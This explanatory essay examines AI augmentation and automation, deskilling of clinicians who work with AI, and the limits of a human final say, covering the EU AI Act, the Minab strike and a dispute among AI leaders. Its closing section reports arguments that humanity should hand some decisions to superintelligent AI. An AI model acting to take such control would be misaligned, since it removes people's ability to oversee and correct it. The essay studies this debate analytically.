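Acemoglu and colleagues make nine proposals. Some would change incentives directly, by taxing labour and software more evenly, enforcing competition law against dominant AI firms, and giving people more control over the use of their work to train AI. Others would use public money, through research grants and prize competitions for AI that supports workers, and through spending on health care and education. The American government pays for 43 per cent of health care, so its payment rules can influence which AI systems hospitals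 buy. The remaining proposals would build AI expertise in government, give workers a say in how employers use AI, and loosen occupational licensing so that, for example, nurses using AI could do some of the work now reserved for doctors.

Gans complains that the proposals have no obvious connection to a specific market failure. That criticism is unfair to the tax proposal, which addresses a measurable distortion, but it has some merit when applied to the call for more government expertise. The licensing proposal also partly conflicts with the goal of making expertise more valuable, since it would make doctors' skills less scarce, though it may still be one of the best proposals for patients.

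### How much people delegate to AI

If the market strongly favoured replacement, people should be handing over more and more of their work. The Anthropic Economic Index tracks this by classifying samples of conversations with Claude. It counts a conversation as "augmentation" if the user and the model work together, and as "automation" if the user simply hands over a task. (This sense of "augmentation" describes how people work and doesn't show that they did better with the AI.)

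PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* reports that 52 per cent of conversations with Claude in November 2025 were augmentation and 45 per cent were automation. Automation was more common among businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software. In a February 2026 sample, Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation had risen slightly in both conversations and this business use.

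These figures probably understate delegation, because one delegated task can involve far more work than one conversation. In the June edition of the Index, Anthropic (2026) compared its chat products with Claude Code, a tool in which the model carries out long tasks by itself. People writing a blog post or article typically went through 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat, but gave a single instruction in Claude Code. The difference persisted when both products ran the same model, so product design seems to affect how much people delegate, independently of the model's capability.

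People stayed more involved in better-paid work. Conversations about tasks from the highest-paid third of occupations had 1.53 times as many user turns as those about tasks from the lowest-paid third. This fits the cost comparison, since mistakes in better-paid work probably cost more. But more turns don't prove that people were correcting the AI, and the Index covers only one company's users. It doesn't show how hospitals, courts or child protection agencies divide decisions between people and AI.

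### When keeping a person does harm

The debate about markets concerns workers, but high-stakes decisions are meant to benefit other people. Autor and Manyika themselves describe human experts as fallible, inconsistent and expensive, and note that they are especially scarce in poorer countries. If an AI alone makes better decisions than a doctor who can overrule it, letting the doctor overrule it will harm some patients. In 1,000 cases like those in the kidney trial, the doctors using GPT-5 would have left out the right diagnosis in about 196 more cases than GPT-5 alone.

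Cheaper decisions can also save lives, because the same budget covers more people. Suppose 50,000 people need a scan, 1 in 100 has cancer, and a health service has $110,000 to spend on reading the scans.

| | Cost per scan | Scans read | Share of cancers caught | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Radiologist with AI** | $11 | 10,000 | 90% | 90 |
| **AI alone** | $1 | 50,000 | 85% | 425 |

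The radiologist makes each reading more accurate, but requiring one would leave 335 more cancers undetected. The example leaves out the cost of scans, follow-up tests and treatment, any of which could be the real constraint. It applies best where there are very few radiologists.

Defendants could also benefit if using an algorithm meant that fewer of them were held needlessly. In Dane County, however, following the risk score alone would have led to considerably more needless bail than the judge's decisions did. Any argument for or against replacement therefore needs evidence about the particular system and decision.

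Protecting experts' incomes is a weak reason to accept worse decisions, because a government could pay for retraining or early retirement without putting patients at risk. Keeping their expertise available in case the AI fails is a better reason, since training a new radiologist takes years.

### Testing people and AI together

To make the cost comparison, an organisation needs to know how many errors a person prevents and how many they add, which a benchmark that tests AI alone doesn't measure. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position*, propose "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI do a task together. The designers of such a test specify who takes part, what the person and the AI can see and do, and how to score the result.

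Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* expresses the result as

Y = f(K, L)

where Y is performance, K is the amount of computing the AI uses and L is the number of minutes the person spends. The human alone scores f(0, L), the AI alone f(K, 0) and the team f(K, L), so a single test can check for both augmentation and complementarity.

The formula also covers intermediate options between full automation and full review. Suppose an error costs $20,000 and a radiologist's time costs $5 a minute. If the first minute on a scan raises accuracy by one percentage point, it is worth $200. If the tenth minute raises it by only 0.005 points, it is worth $1, which is less than it costs, so the radiologist should stop before then.

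In *Position*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) make a similar proposal, partly because they think testing people and AI together would encourage developers to build AI that asks useful questions and helps people learn. They would keep tests of AI alone for basic screening, use simulated people while developing a system, and test it with real people before deployment. For a first trial, they suggest having programmers fix real software problems alone, alongside an AI, or by taking turns with it, and comparing the results with those of the AI alone. The programmers would also work unaided before and after the trial, to show whether their own skills had changed.

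Some evidence suggests that different models would do best if they were tested with people rather than alone. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) had AI models either do seven work tasks themselves or write advice for a weaker model that did them. On five of the tasks, the model that did the work best was not the best adviser. On three tasks, the weaker model did better without advice than with any model's advice. But no people took part, and a person might ignore bad advice that a weak model would follow.

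Tests with real people are slow and expensive, and their results vary with the participants' skill, including their skill at using AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest sharing the cost through common testing platforms and testing each person under several conditions. They acknowledge that simulated people probably show less bias, fatigue and variety than real ones. A test of people working with AI may also be out of date by the time it is finished, as many of the trials with doctors were.

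A study's choice of tasks can determine its result. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested 45 programmers on problems with unclear requirements, diagrams and poorly documented code. AI alone solved 0.67 per cent, people alone 18.89 per cent and people with AI 31.11 per cent. This is complementarity, but the researchers had kept only the kinds of problem that AI almost always failed, so the result doesn't show how often people improve on AI alone in ordinary programming. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids selecting for AI failure by using 322 jobs that clients had paid freelancers to do, although it includes only simple, clearly defined ones. A hospital could similarly test its doctors and its AI on a random sample of its past cases, provided it had later learned the right answers.

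## Loss of skill through reliance on AI

A hospital that tests its doctors and its AI on past cases learns how well they decide together now. That result may not last, because doctors who work with AI for years may get worse at the task without it. This loss of unaided ability is called deskilling. To show that it has happened, researchers have to test the same people without AI before and after a period of working with it, and rule out other causes.

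Poor unaided performance can have causes other than loss of skill. A trainee who has always had AI may never have learned to read a scan alone. A good radiologist may miss a tumour through a lapse of attention, like Dell'Acqua's recruiters who stopped checking a reliable AI. That radiologist would find the tumour on a second, careful look, while a deskilled one would probably miss it again.

Some losses of skill are harmless. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about a Polish study of the same name. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts, as they did with calculators. The letter argues that this becomes unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve the abilities people need when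 the tool is absent or wrong.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), a *Nature* survey of the evidence, describes a clear case of deskilling from an older kind of software. When a group of accountants lost access to an automated system they had used for more than a decade, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained how automation can leave people without a skill when they most need it. Engineers automate a chemical plant because a computer controls it better than a person does, but they keep an operator to watch the computer and take over if it fails. Skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching may have become inexperienced at controlling the plant. The operator also takes over only when something has gone wrong, which makes the plant harder to control than usual.

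Knowledge fades too, and people can retrieve it quickly only if they use it often. They build it up by acting and seeing what happens, which classroom teaching can't replace. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned by running them manually, and that later generations would not have the same skills. A plant could therefore seem safe for years while its original operators were still working there.

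Even highly motivated people can stay attentive for only about half an hour when monitoring a computer display where almost nothing happens. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

The pilots of Flight 447, who had little recent practice at flying by hand, fit this account closely. Selective automation could create the same problem in a hospital if the program handled the routine scans and left radiologists only the difficult ones. The argument is weaker when the AI only gives advice, because the doctor still examines every patient and keeps practising. Experiments are needed to test whether that is enough practice to maintain the doctor's skill.

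### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves. The standard measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Afterwards, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

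The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed at about 6 per 100 examinations, though there were too few to rule out a change.

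The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have caused the drop. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. New technology also tends to change how a department works, and the study did not measure those changes. Osmani doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits.

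That last objection matters for the definition because a doctor who is used to waiting for the program to mark a growth may search less carefully on days without it, yet still be able to search well. The researchers told The Hospitalist that the drop was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates. Better doctors may have had more skill to lose, but a centre whose initial rate was high partly by luck would also tend to see its rate fall. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues, the researchers called their work "hypothesis-generating".

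If the drop was real, trials run after doctors have started using AI could overstate its benefit. Suppose doctors found adenomas in 28 per cent of patients before they had AI, and afterwards in 30 per cent with it and 22 per cent without it. A trial comparing days with and without AI would show a gain of 8 percentage points, although detection had risen by only 2 points since before AI was introduced.

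### A Norwegian study that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors performed before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
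| **Seven less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **Six experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided performance changed significantly. Six of the 13 doctors found fewer growths than before, five found more and two stayed about the same.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had given it up, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians may also never have come to rely on the program, since it hadn't helped them. The Norwegian study doesn't rule out a sizeable loss either, because its interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 per cent to about 23. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some deskilling.

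In a study that Pedersen and colleagues discuss, Okumura and colleagues tracked doctors for three years after AI was introduced and found no decline in their unaided detection. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a comment on that study, calls the result "a reassuring signal", but the experience the doctors gained over those three years could also have masked a loss of skill.

Lenharo cites a June 2026 survey of American health workers in which 70 per cent of nurses and 77 per cent of physicians feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The survey is evidence only of opinion, since people can fear a loss that never happens or fail to notice one that already has.

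### Learning a skill with AI at hand

The evidence that AI can stop people from learning something new is stronger. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used. A randomly chosen half could ask GPT-4o for help. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 50 per cent on average, compared with 67 per cent for the group without AI, and was not significantly faster at the tasks. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer most needs to correct an AI. The group without AI had made more mistakes during the tasks and had to fix them alone.

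Screen recordings showed that people used the AI in very different ways.

| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Had it write code, then asked questions about the code** | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| **Asked for code and explanations together** | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| **Asked only about concepts** | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| **Left all the coding to it** | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
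| **Asked questions at first, then left the coding to it** | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| **Had it repeatedly fix or check their code** | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. The instruction to finish as fast as possible probably discouraged learning too. Lenharo presents this experiment as evidence that skills are eroding, but the programmers had no skill with this library to lose. The experiment measures what people fail to learn in an hour, and can't show whether they would catch up later.

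Other studies also suggest that relying on AI can reduce skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was unavailable. They may have been the people who found the puzzles hardest, but people also asked more often when help was cheaper.

People may learn better with AI when it points something out and leaves them to judge it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI and three who had learned without it. In their first 1,000 unaided examinations each, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of patients and the others in 30.3 per cent. The AI-trained doctors also seemed to spend longer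 looking, perhaps because frequent alerts had taught them to search thoroughly. But with only three doctors in each group, one or two talented people could explain the difference, however many patients they examined.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why the larger question remains open. Experiments can measure what people learn, but only on a small scale. Records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but don't show what those people could do without AI.

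### How a team can lose its advantage

Deskilling threatens complementarity because the person contributes by correcting the AI's errors. In the earlier example of the radiologist and program that judged 1,000 scans, the radiologist's unaided accuracy might fall from 80 to 72 per cent after five years of working with the program, while the program stays the same. When the two disagree, the radiologist would still accept 80 per cent of the program's correct answers and keep their own answer on half of the scans where only the radiologist is right.

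| Scans out of 1,000 | First year | Fifth year |
|---|---|---|
| **Both right** | 720 | 680 |
| **Only AI right** | 130 | 170 |
| **Only radiologist right** | 80 | 40 |
| **Neither right** | 70 | 110 |
| **Radiologist alone right** | 800 | 720 |
| **AI alone right** | 850 | 850 |
| **Team right** | 864 | 836 |

In the first year, the radiologist corrects 40 of the AI's errors and rejects 26 of its correct answers, so the team gets 14 more scans right than the AI alone. In the fifth year, the radiologist corrects 20 errors and rejects 34 correct answers, so the team gets 14 fewer scans right than the AI alone. A law that requires a doctor to oversee the AI would therefore be less useful in the fifth year than in the first.

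A hospital that measured only augmentation would miss the radiologist's loss of skill. The radiologist has become worse, so the team's lead over the radiologist alone grows from 64 scans to 116, and the program seems to have become more useful. The hospital would see the loss only if it compared the radiologist's unaided results with those from the first year, or if the program broke down.

### Whether better technology makes the old skill unnecessary

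In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, a November *Newsweek* report (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls a similar fear. Younger surgeons were learning to operate through small cuts or with robots, and he worried that they would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Over the next 15 to 20 years, the technology improved until surgeons could handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

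This reply holds when the new technology also handles the emergencies that used to require the old skill. It also helps if people can tell when the technology has failed, as a surgeon usually can when a patient is bleeding. But in diagnosis, noticing the failure often requires the skill that people are at risk of losing. A doctor who can no longer read scans cannot tell that the program has missed a tumour.

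A good enough AI would make the loss of skill harmless. If a program were right on 998 of 1,000 scans, even a perfect radiologist could correct only two errors, and a hospital might reasonably stop maintaining the skill, provided it had a backup for breakdowns. The loss is dangerous before then, when the AI is good enough for people to stop practising but still makes errors that they could have caught. Greater reliability alone doesn't remove this danger. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed reported failures and found that the problems Bainbridge had described three decades earlier persisted in faster and more dependable systems, though reported cases can't show how common the problems are.

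### Keeping people in practice

Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impossible. Simulators cannot reproduce unforeseen faults, so the training should teach general problem-solving strategies rather than set responses. Operators at one plant evidently wanted the practice, because they switched to manual control on the night shift unless managers were there to stop them.

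Van de Sande and colleagues similarly recommend that doctors have scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and that their results with and without it be recorded separately. In the scan example, suppose reading 100 of every 1,000 scans alone would keep the radiologist's accuracy at 80 per cent. The team would then get about 858 of every 1,000 scans right each year. That is 6 fewer than it would get right in the first year by using the AI on every scan, but 22 more than in the fifth.

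Doctors could avoid even that small drawback by recording their own answer before they see the AI's. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) suggests teaching this habit in medical training. Answering first did little to improve decisions in the experiments described earlier, but it might still preserve doctors' ability to decide without AI.

Nobody has shown that any of these measures prevents deskilling. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is currently "no established solution". The Polish results give some reason to doubt that regular work without AI is enough. Detection fell even though the AI was off for almost half of the examinations after its introduction, although AI may not have caused the drop. Practice on recorded examinations with known answers might work better than ordinary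 work, because doctors learn what they missed.

Deskilling is also hard to measure. To have an 80 per cent chance of picking up a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies from before AI was introduced and 820 from after. A whole department could manage that, but the Polish doctors averaged only 34 each in the later period. To check individual doctors, a hospital would do better to test them all on the same set of recorded cases.

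Making people aware of the risk may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered advice. The course may have helped somewhat, but the trial could not show this because it included no untrained doctors for comparison.

A test without AI can at least show which learners have acquired the skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming practice website. Those whose records showed stronger signs of a practice style associated with AI improved more slowly, except for people linked to the rosters of two elite contests. The paper's explanation is that qualifying for such contests depends on people's own skill, and so favours those who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it.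 A hospital could likewise require trainees to pass an unaided test before they start reading scans with an AI program.

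## Whether a human final say keeps human judgement in charge

A radiologist who has passed a test without AI help can recognise an AI program's mistakes, but will probably miss many of them if the hospital allows only 30 seconds per scan. Many rules nevertheless rely on a human final say, which lets a person accept or reject whatever the AI proposes. The European Union restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", and Canada requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses high-risk AI, as Green (2021) notes in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*.

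The argument for such rules runs as follows:

1. The person has enough time and information to judge the case.
2. The person can recognise when the AI is wrong.
3. The person is free to override it.
4. The person answers for the result, and so has a reason to take care.
5. So the decision reflects the person's judgement and not just the AI's output.

The protection can be weak even if each of the first three premises is partly true. If the AI's errors are spread evenly across cases, then

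share of errors corrected = share of cases examined × share of errors recognised × share of recognised errors overridden

Suppose an AI that assesses benefit claims makes 50 errors in every 1,000. An official has time to examine 40 per cent of the claims, recognises 60 per cent of the errors in them, and overrides 80 per cent of those. The official corrects about 10 of the 50 errors and signs the other 40. Making overrides easier would help only a little, because an official who overrode every error they recognised would still correct only 12. An official with time to examine every claim would correct 24.

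The official's approval rate of about 99 per cent wouldn't reveal this problem to the office, because a perfect reviewer would approve just as many decisions from an AI that was right 99 per cent of the time. The office would learn more by planting claims with known errors and counting how many the official catches.

### How well the premises hold

Sometimes a decision is too urgent for a person to review. In Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gives the example of a plane on its way to bomb South Korea, with no time for a person to approve an interception. In such cases, people can only exercise judgement beforehand, by deciding how certain the system must be before it fires. In hospitals and courts, the lack of time is more often due to staffing, which the institution can change.

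The evidence on whether people recognise an AI's errors is mixed. Online raters corrected fewer of a model's mistakes once they had seen its suggestions, whereas hotline staff in Allegheny County, who had other information to compare with the risk scores, often did not follow the faulty ones. People can also lose this ability over time through deskilling, even if they had it when the institution adopted the AI.

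Some errors are hard to recognise because people disagree about what counts as one. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a program that selects job candidates for interview. Its developer regards the result as fair if the selection rate for women is at least 80 per cent of the rate for men. The program picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's. But one more woman would make the rates equal, so a recruiter could reasonably attribute the gap to chance. The selection fails the developer's test, but the recruiter still has to decide whether it was unfair.

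Even when people are allowed to override a tool, the rules can make overriding harder than agreeing. Allegheny County's staff needed a supervisor's approval to reject the tool's advice on its highest-risk cases, but not to accept it. A rule like this may be sensible if the tool is usually right, but it makes agreement weaker evidence that staff judged the case themselves.

### What European law requires

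Article 14 of the EU's AI Act tries to secure several of these premises by law. It covers high-risk systems, including many used in employment, education, migration and criminal proceedings. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, obliges providers (the companies that develop the systems) to design them so that people can "effectively" oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

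- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

Systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features also need at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police and border control.

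These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a page by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and essential services as examples of the listed fields.

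Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, in this case automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on AI. They argue that the duty to address it should not fall on the provider alone. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the employer controls the workload, training and working environment, which also affect the bias. A separate article requires employers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could plausibly read the duty into that article. Otherwise, a provider might satisfy the law with a warning, even if an official with 400 claims to approve has no time to heed it.

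The duty is also hard to enforce, because an official who approves a wrong recommendation may have followed the AI or made the same mistake independently. In the Spanish consultations described earlier, doctors often matched the AI's wrong diagnosis even when they couldn't see it. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts, who could check the time stamps on decisions. A log showing 400 approvals in an hour, or one every nine seconds, would be good evidence that nobody was reading the claims, though it wouldn't show which approvals were wrong. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is still no clear standard for effective oversight.

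Article 14 mentions the risk of relying too much on advice, but not the risk of rejecting good advice. Most of the doctors in the earlier trials lost more accuracy by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice, and a warning about automation bias could make that worse. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the omission may reflect a choice to accept some human error in order to preserve human autonomy. That defence is coherent, but the people harmed by those errors are often patients and applicants, who did not make that choice.

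### Rules that make bad systems acceptable

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, including 23 laws and bills. He defined oversight as a person's judgement at the moment the algorithm produces a particular result. Green concluded that most research shows people can't reliably do what these policies require.

His more important objection is that the policies can do harm. Suppose an agency wants to use an inaccurate algorithm to detect benefit fraud. Critics object, the agency replies that an official will make every final decision, and the legislature is satisfied. If the official can't catch the algorithm's errors, the promise protects no one and removes the pressure to fix the algorithm. When the errors come to light, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame the official.

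Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that staff make better decisions with it and can oversee it as planned. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only if it was approved. An algorithm that violated basic rights would be unacceptable however many people supervised it.

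Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it does not let a person make up for a bad system, because it directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the system has met the Act's other requirements. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the law requires effective oversight, so a reviewer who makes no difference would not satisfy it. This answers Green only if regulators can tell effective oversight from nominal oversight, and nobody yet knows how to test for that.

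Green's claim about people's abilities now looks too broad, given the Allegheny staff and the court reviewers who caught most of an AI's mistakes. But his proposal doesn't depend on that claim. An agency whose staff do catch errors could show this in a trial and get its algorithm approved.

### Who takes the blame

The fourth premise, that the person answers for the result, can be true in a way that protects the wrong party. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the person in an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The person nearest a failure takes the blame for it, even with little power to prevent it, and this protects the reputation of the technology and of those who designed and managed it.

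One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, but the reactor was losing water. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so they judged the level from another tank, which stayed full. A valve that should have been open had been closed since a test two days earlier, and no indicator showed it. Newspapers blamed human error. An official commission found problems throughout the plant's management, but stated that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

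Another example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver's job was to watch the car's systems and take over in an emergency, the kind of monitoring Bainbridge found people do badly. When Elish wrote, it was the driver who might face criminal charges.

Elish accepts that the Three Mile Island operators made the accident worse, so the argument allows that the nearest person is sometimes to blame. The defenders' best reply is that responsibility makes people careful, and Laux and Ruschemeier list accountability among the factors that affect automation bias. But accountability can help only when people are able to do better. The operators had no water gauge, and the threat of punishment would not have changed that. A fair test is whether a competent, attentive person with the same time and information would have caught the mistake. If not, the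 responsibility belongs to whoever set those conditions.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the death toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children, and other counts are close. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and managing operations.

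O'Connor writes that several news reports, citing American officials, attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reporting from 凤凰网, gives more detail. The military had identified the site as a military facility years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American intelligence analysts noticed the change in 2019, but recorded it in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which directed the operation, reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

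Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If both the officials and Palantir are right, some staff were relying on a check that the company did not consider its responsibility.

The public still doesn't know what part the AI played. Investigators began work in March and interviewed service members, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, but the Pentagon had not released their findings by 26 November. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target, and quotes retired general David Petraeus, who believes a person made the final decision. No published account establishes what Maven showed that person, how long they looked at it,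 or whether they would have approved the strike without it.

Some coverage has gone further than this evidence allows. Erfan's (2026) newsletter is headlined *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but the Bloomberg investigation it summarises lists over-reliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, old imagery and staffing cuts. Bloomberg's sources are officials involved in an unpublished review.

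If Petraeus is right, a human final say did not save the school. One reason may have been a lack of time. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check whether a target is legitimate. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, though many people may have shared the work and much of the checking may have been done before the war. Another reason may have been a lack of information, since even a person with hours to spare would have needed the 2019 note or a recent photograph.

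People have made similar mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board, and investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. Larry Lewis, who advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. AI that copies existing procedures can make the same errors faster. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision.

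Requiring people to be involved in every military decision would not guarantee such checks, because an officer who approves a target list without reading it is still involved.

### Whether someone must own the decision

Two doctors, Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, argue that doctors should have the final say whether or not they are more accurate than AI. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) describes their October commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosis from written cases and records. But they argue that choosing a treatment is different because it means deciding which risks a particular patient should take. Many patients are unlike the people in clinical trials or want something the trials didn't measure. Good doctors therefore often depart from the technically correct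 answer, and "someone must answer for that deviation".

They also argue that responsibility changes how people decide. A doctor who will answer for the result, and expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". They add that the doctor must still reason about the decision and have a stake in its outcome. By this standard, a doctor who signs whatever the AI proposes doesn't own the decision, and neither does one who has lost the skill to question it.

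The strongest argument against giving a human the final say is that patients may get worse treatment. Suppose an AI alone would choose a suitable treatment for 950 of 1,000 patients, and a doctor with the final say would do so for 920. With the doctor in charge, 30 fewer patients would get a suitable treatment. They would have someone to hold responsible, but most of them would presumably rather have had the treatment.

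If responsibility makes doctors choose better, the improvement is already counted in the 920, so it isn't a further reason to accept the lower figure. Someone can also answer for a decision without making it. A hospital or a developer could investigate mistakes, explain them to patients and pay compensation, just as a car maker answers for faulty brakes without deciding when each driver stops.

Parsons and Rodman's best reply is that nobody can count suitable treatments without knowing what each patient wants. This is a good objection to trials that mark every plan against one answer key, but it more directly supports giving the final say to the patient than to the doctor. A doctor may be the best person to help a frightened or confused patient work out what they want, and could do that without the power to overrule the AI on matters of fact.

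The case against a human final say applies only where someone has shown that the AI alone does better at the real decision, including in the rare disasters that small trials miss. The bail score in Dane County, for example, did not meet that test.

### The dispute among AI company leaders

A similar but larger disagreement became public in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people at Anthropic think humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people). On this view, once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over control is irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare handing over control to letting self-driving cars replace human drivers once the cars are statistically safer.

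Mills quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". Amodei also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people make worse decisions.

Leaders of rival companies objected to the general idea, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation that AI will take over a "silent consensus", and his essay *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) gives his personal views. Ball said people share this expectation because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That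 AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will". He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He called AI governing society "a terrible idea" but described his view of AI completing a task as "mixed" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*). His examples of tasks were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software, and he said that automating such work "will save a lot of lives" in many cases (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

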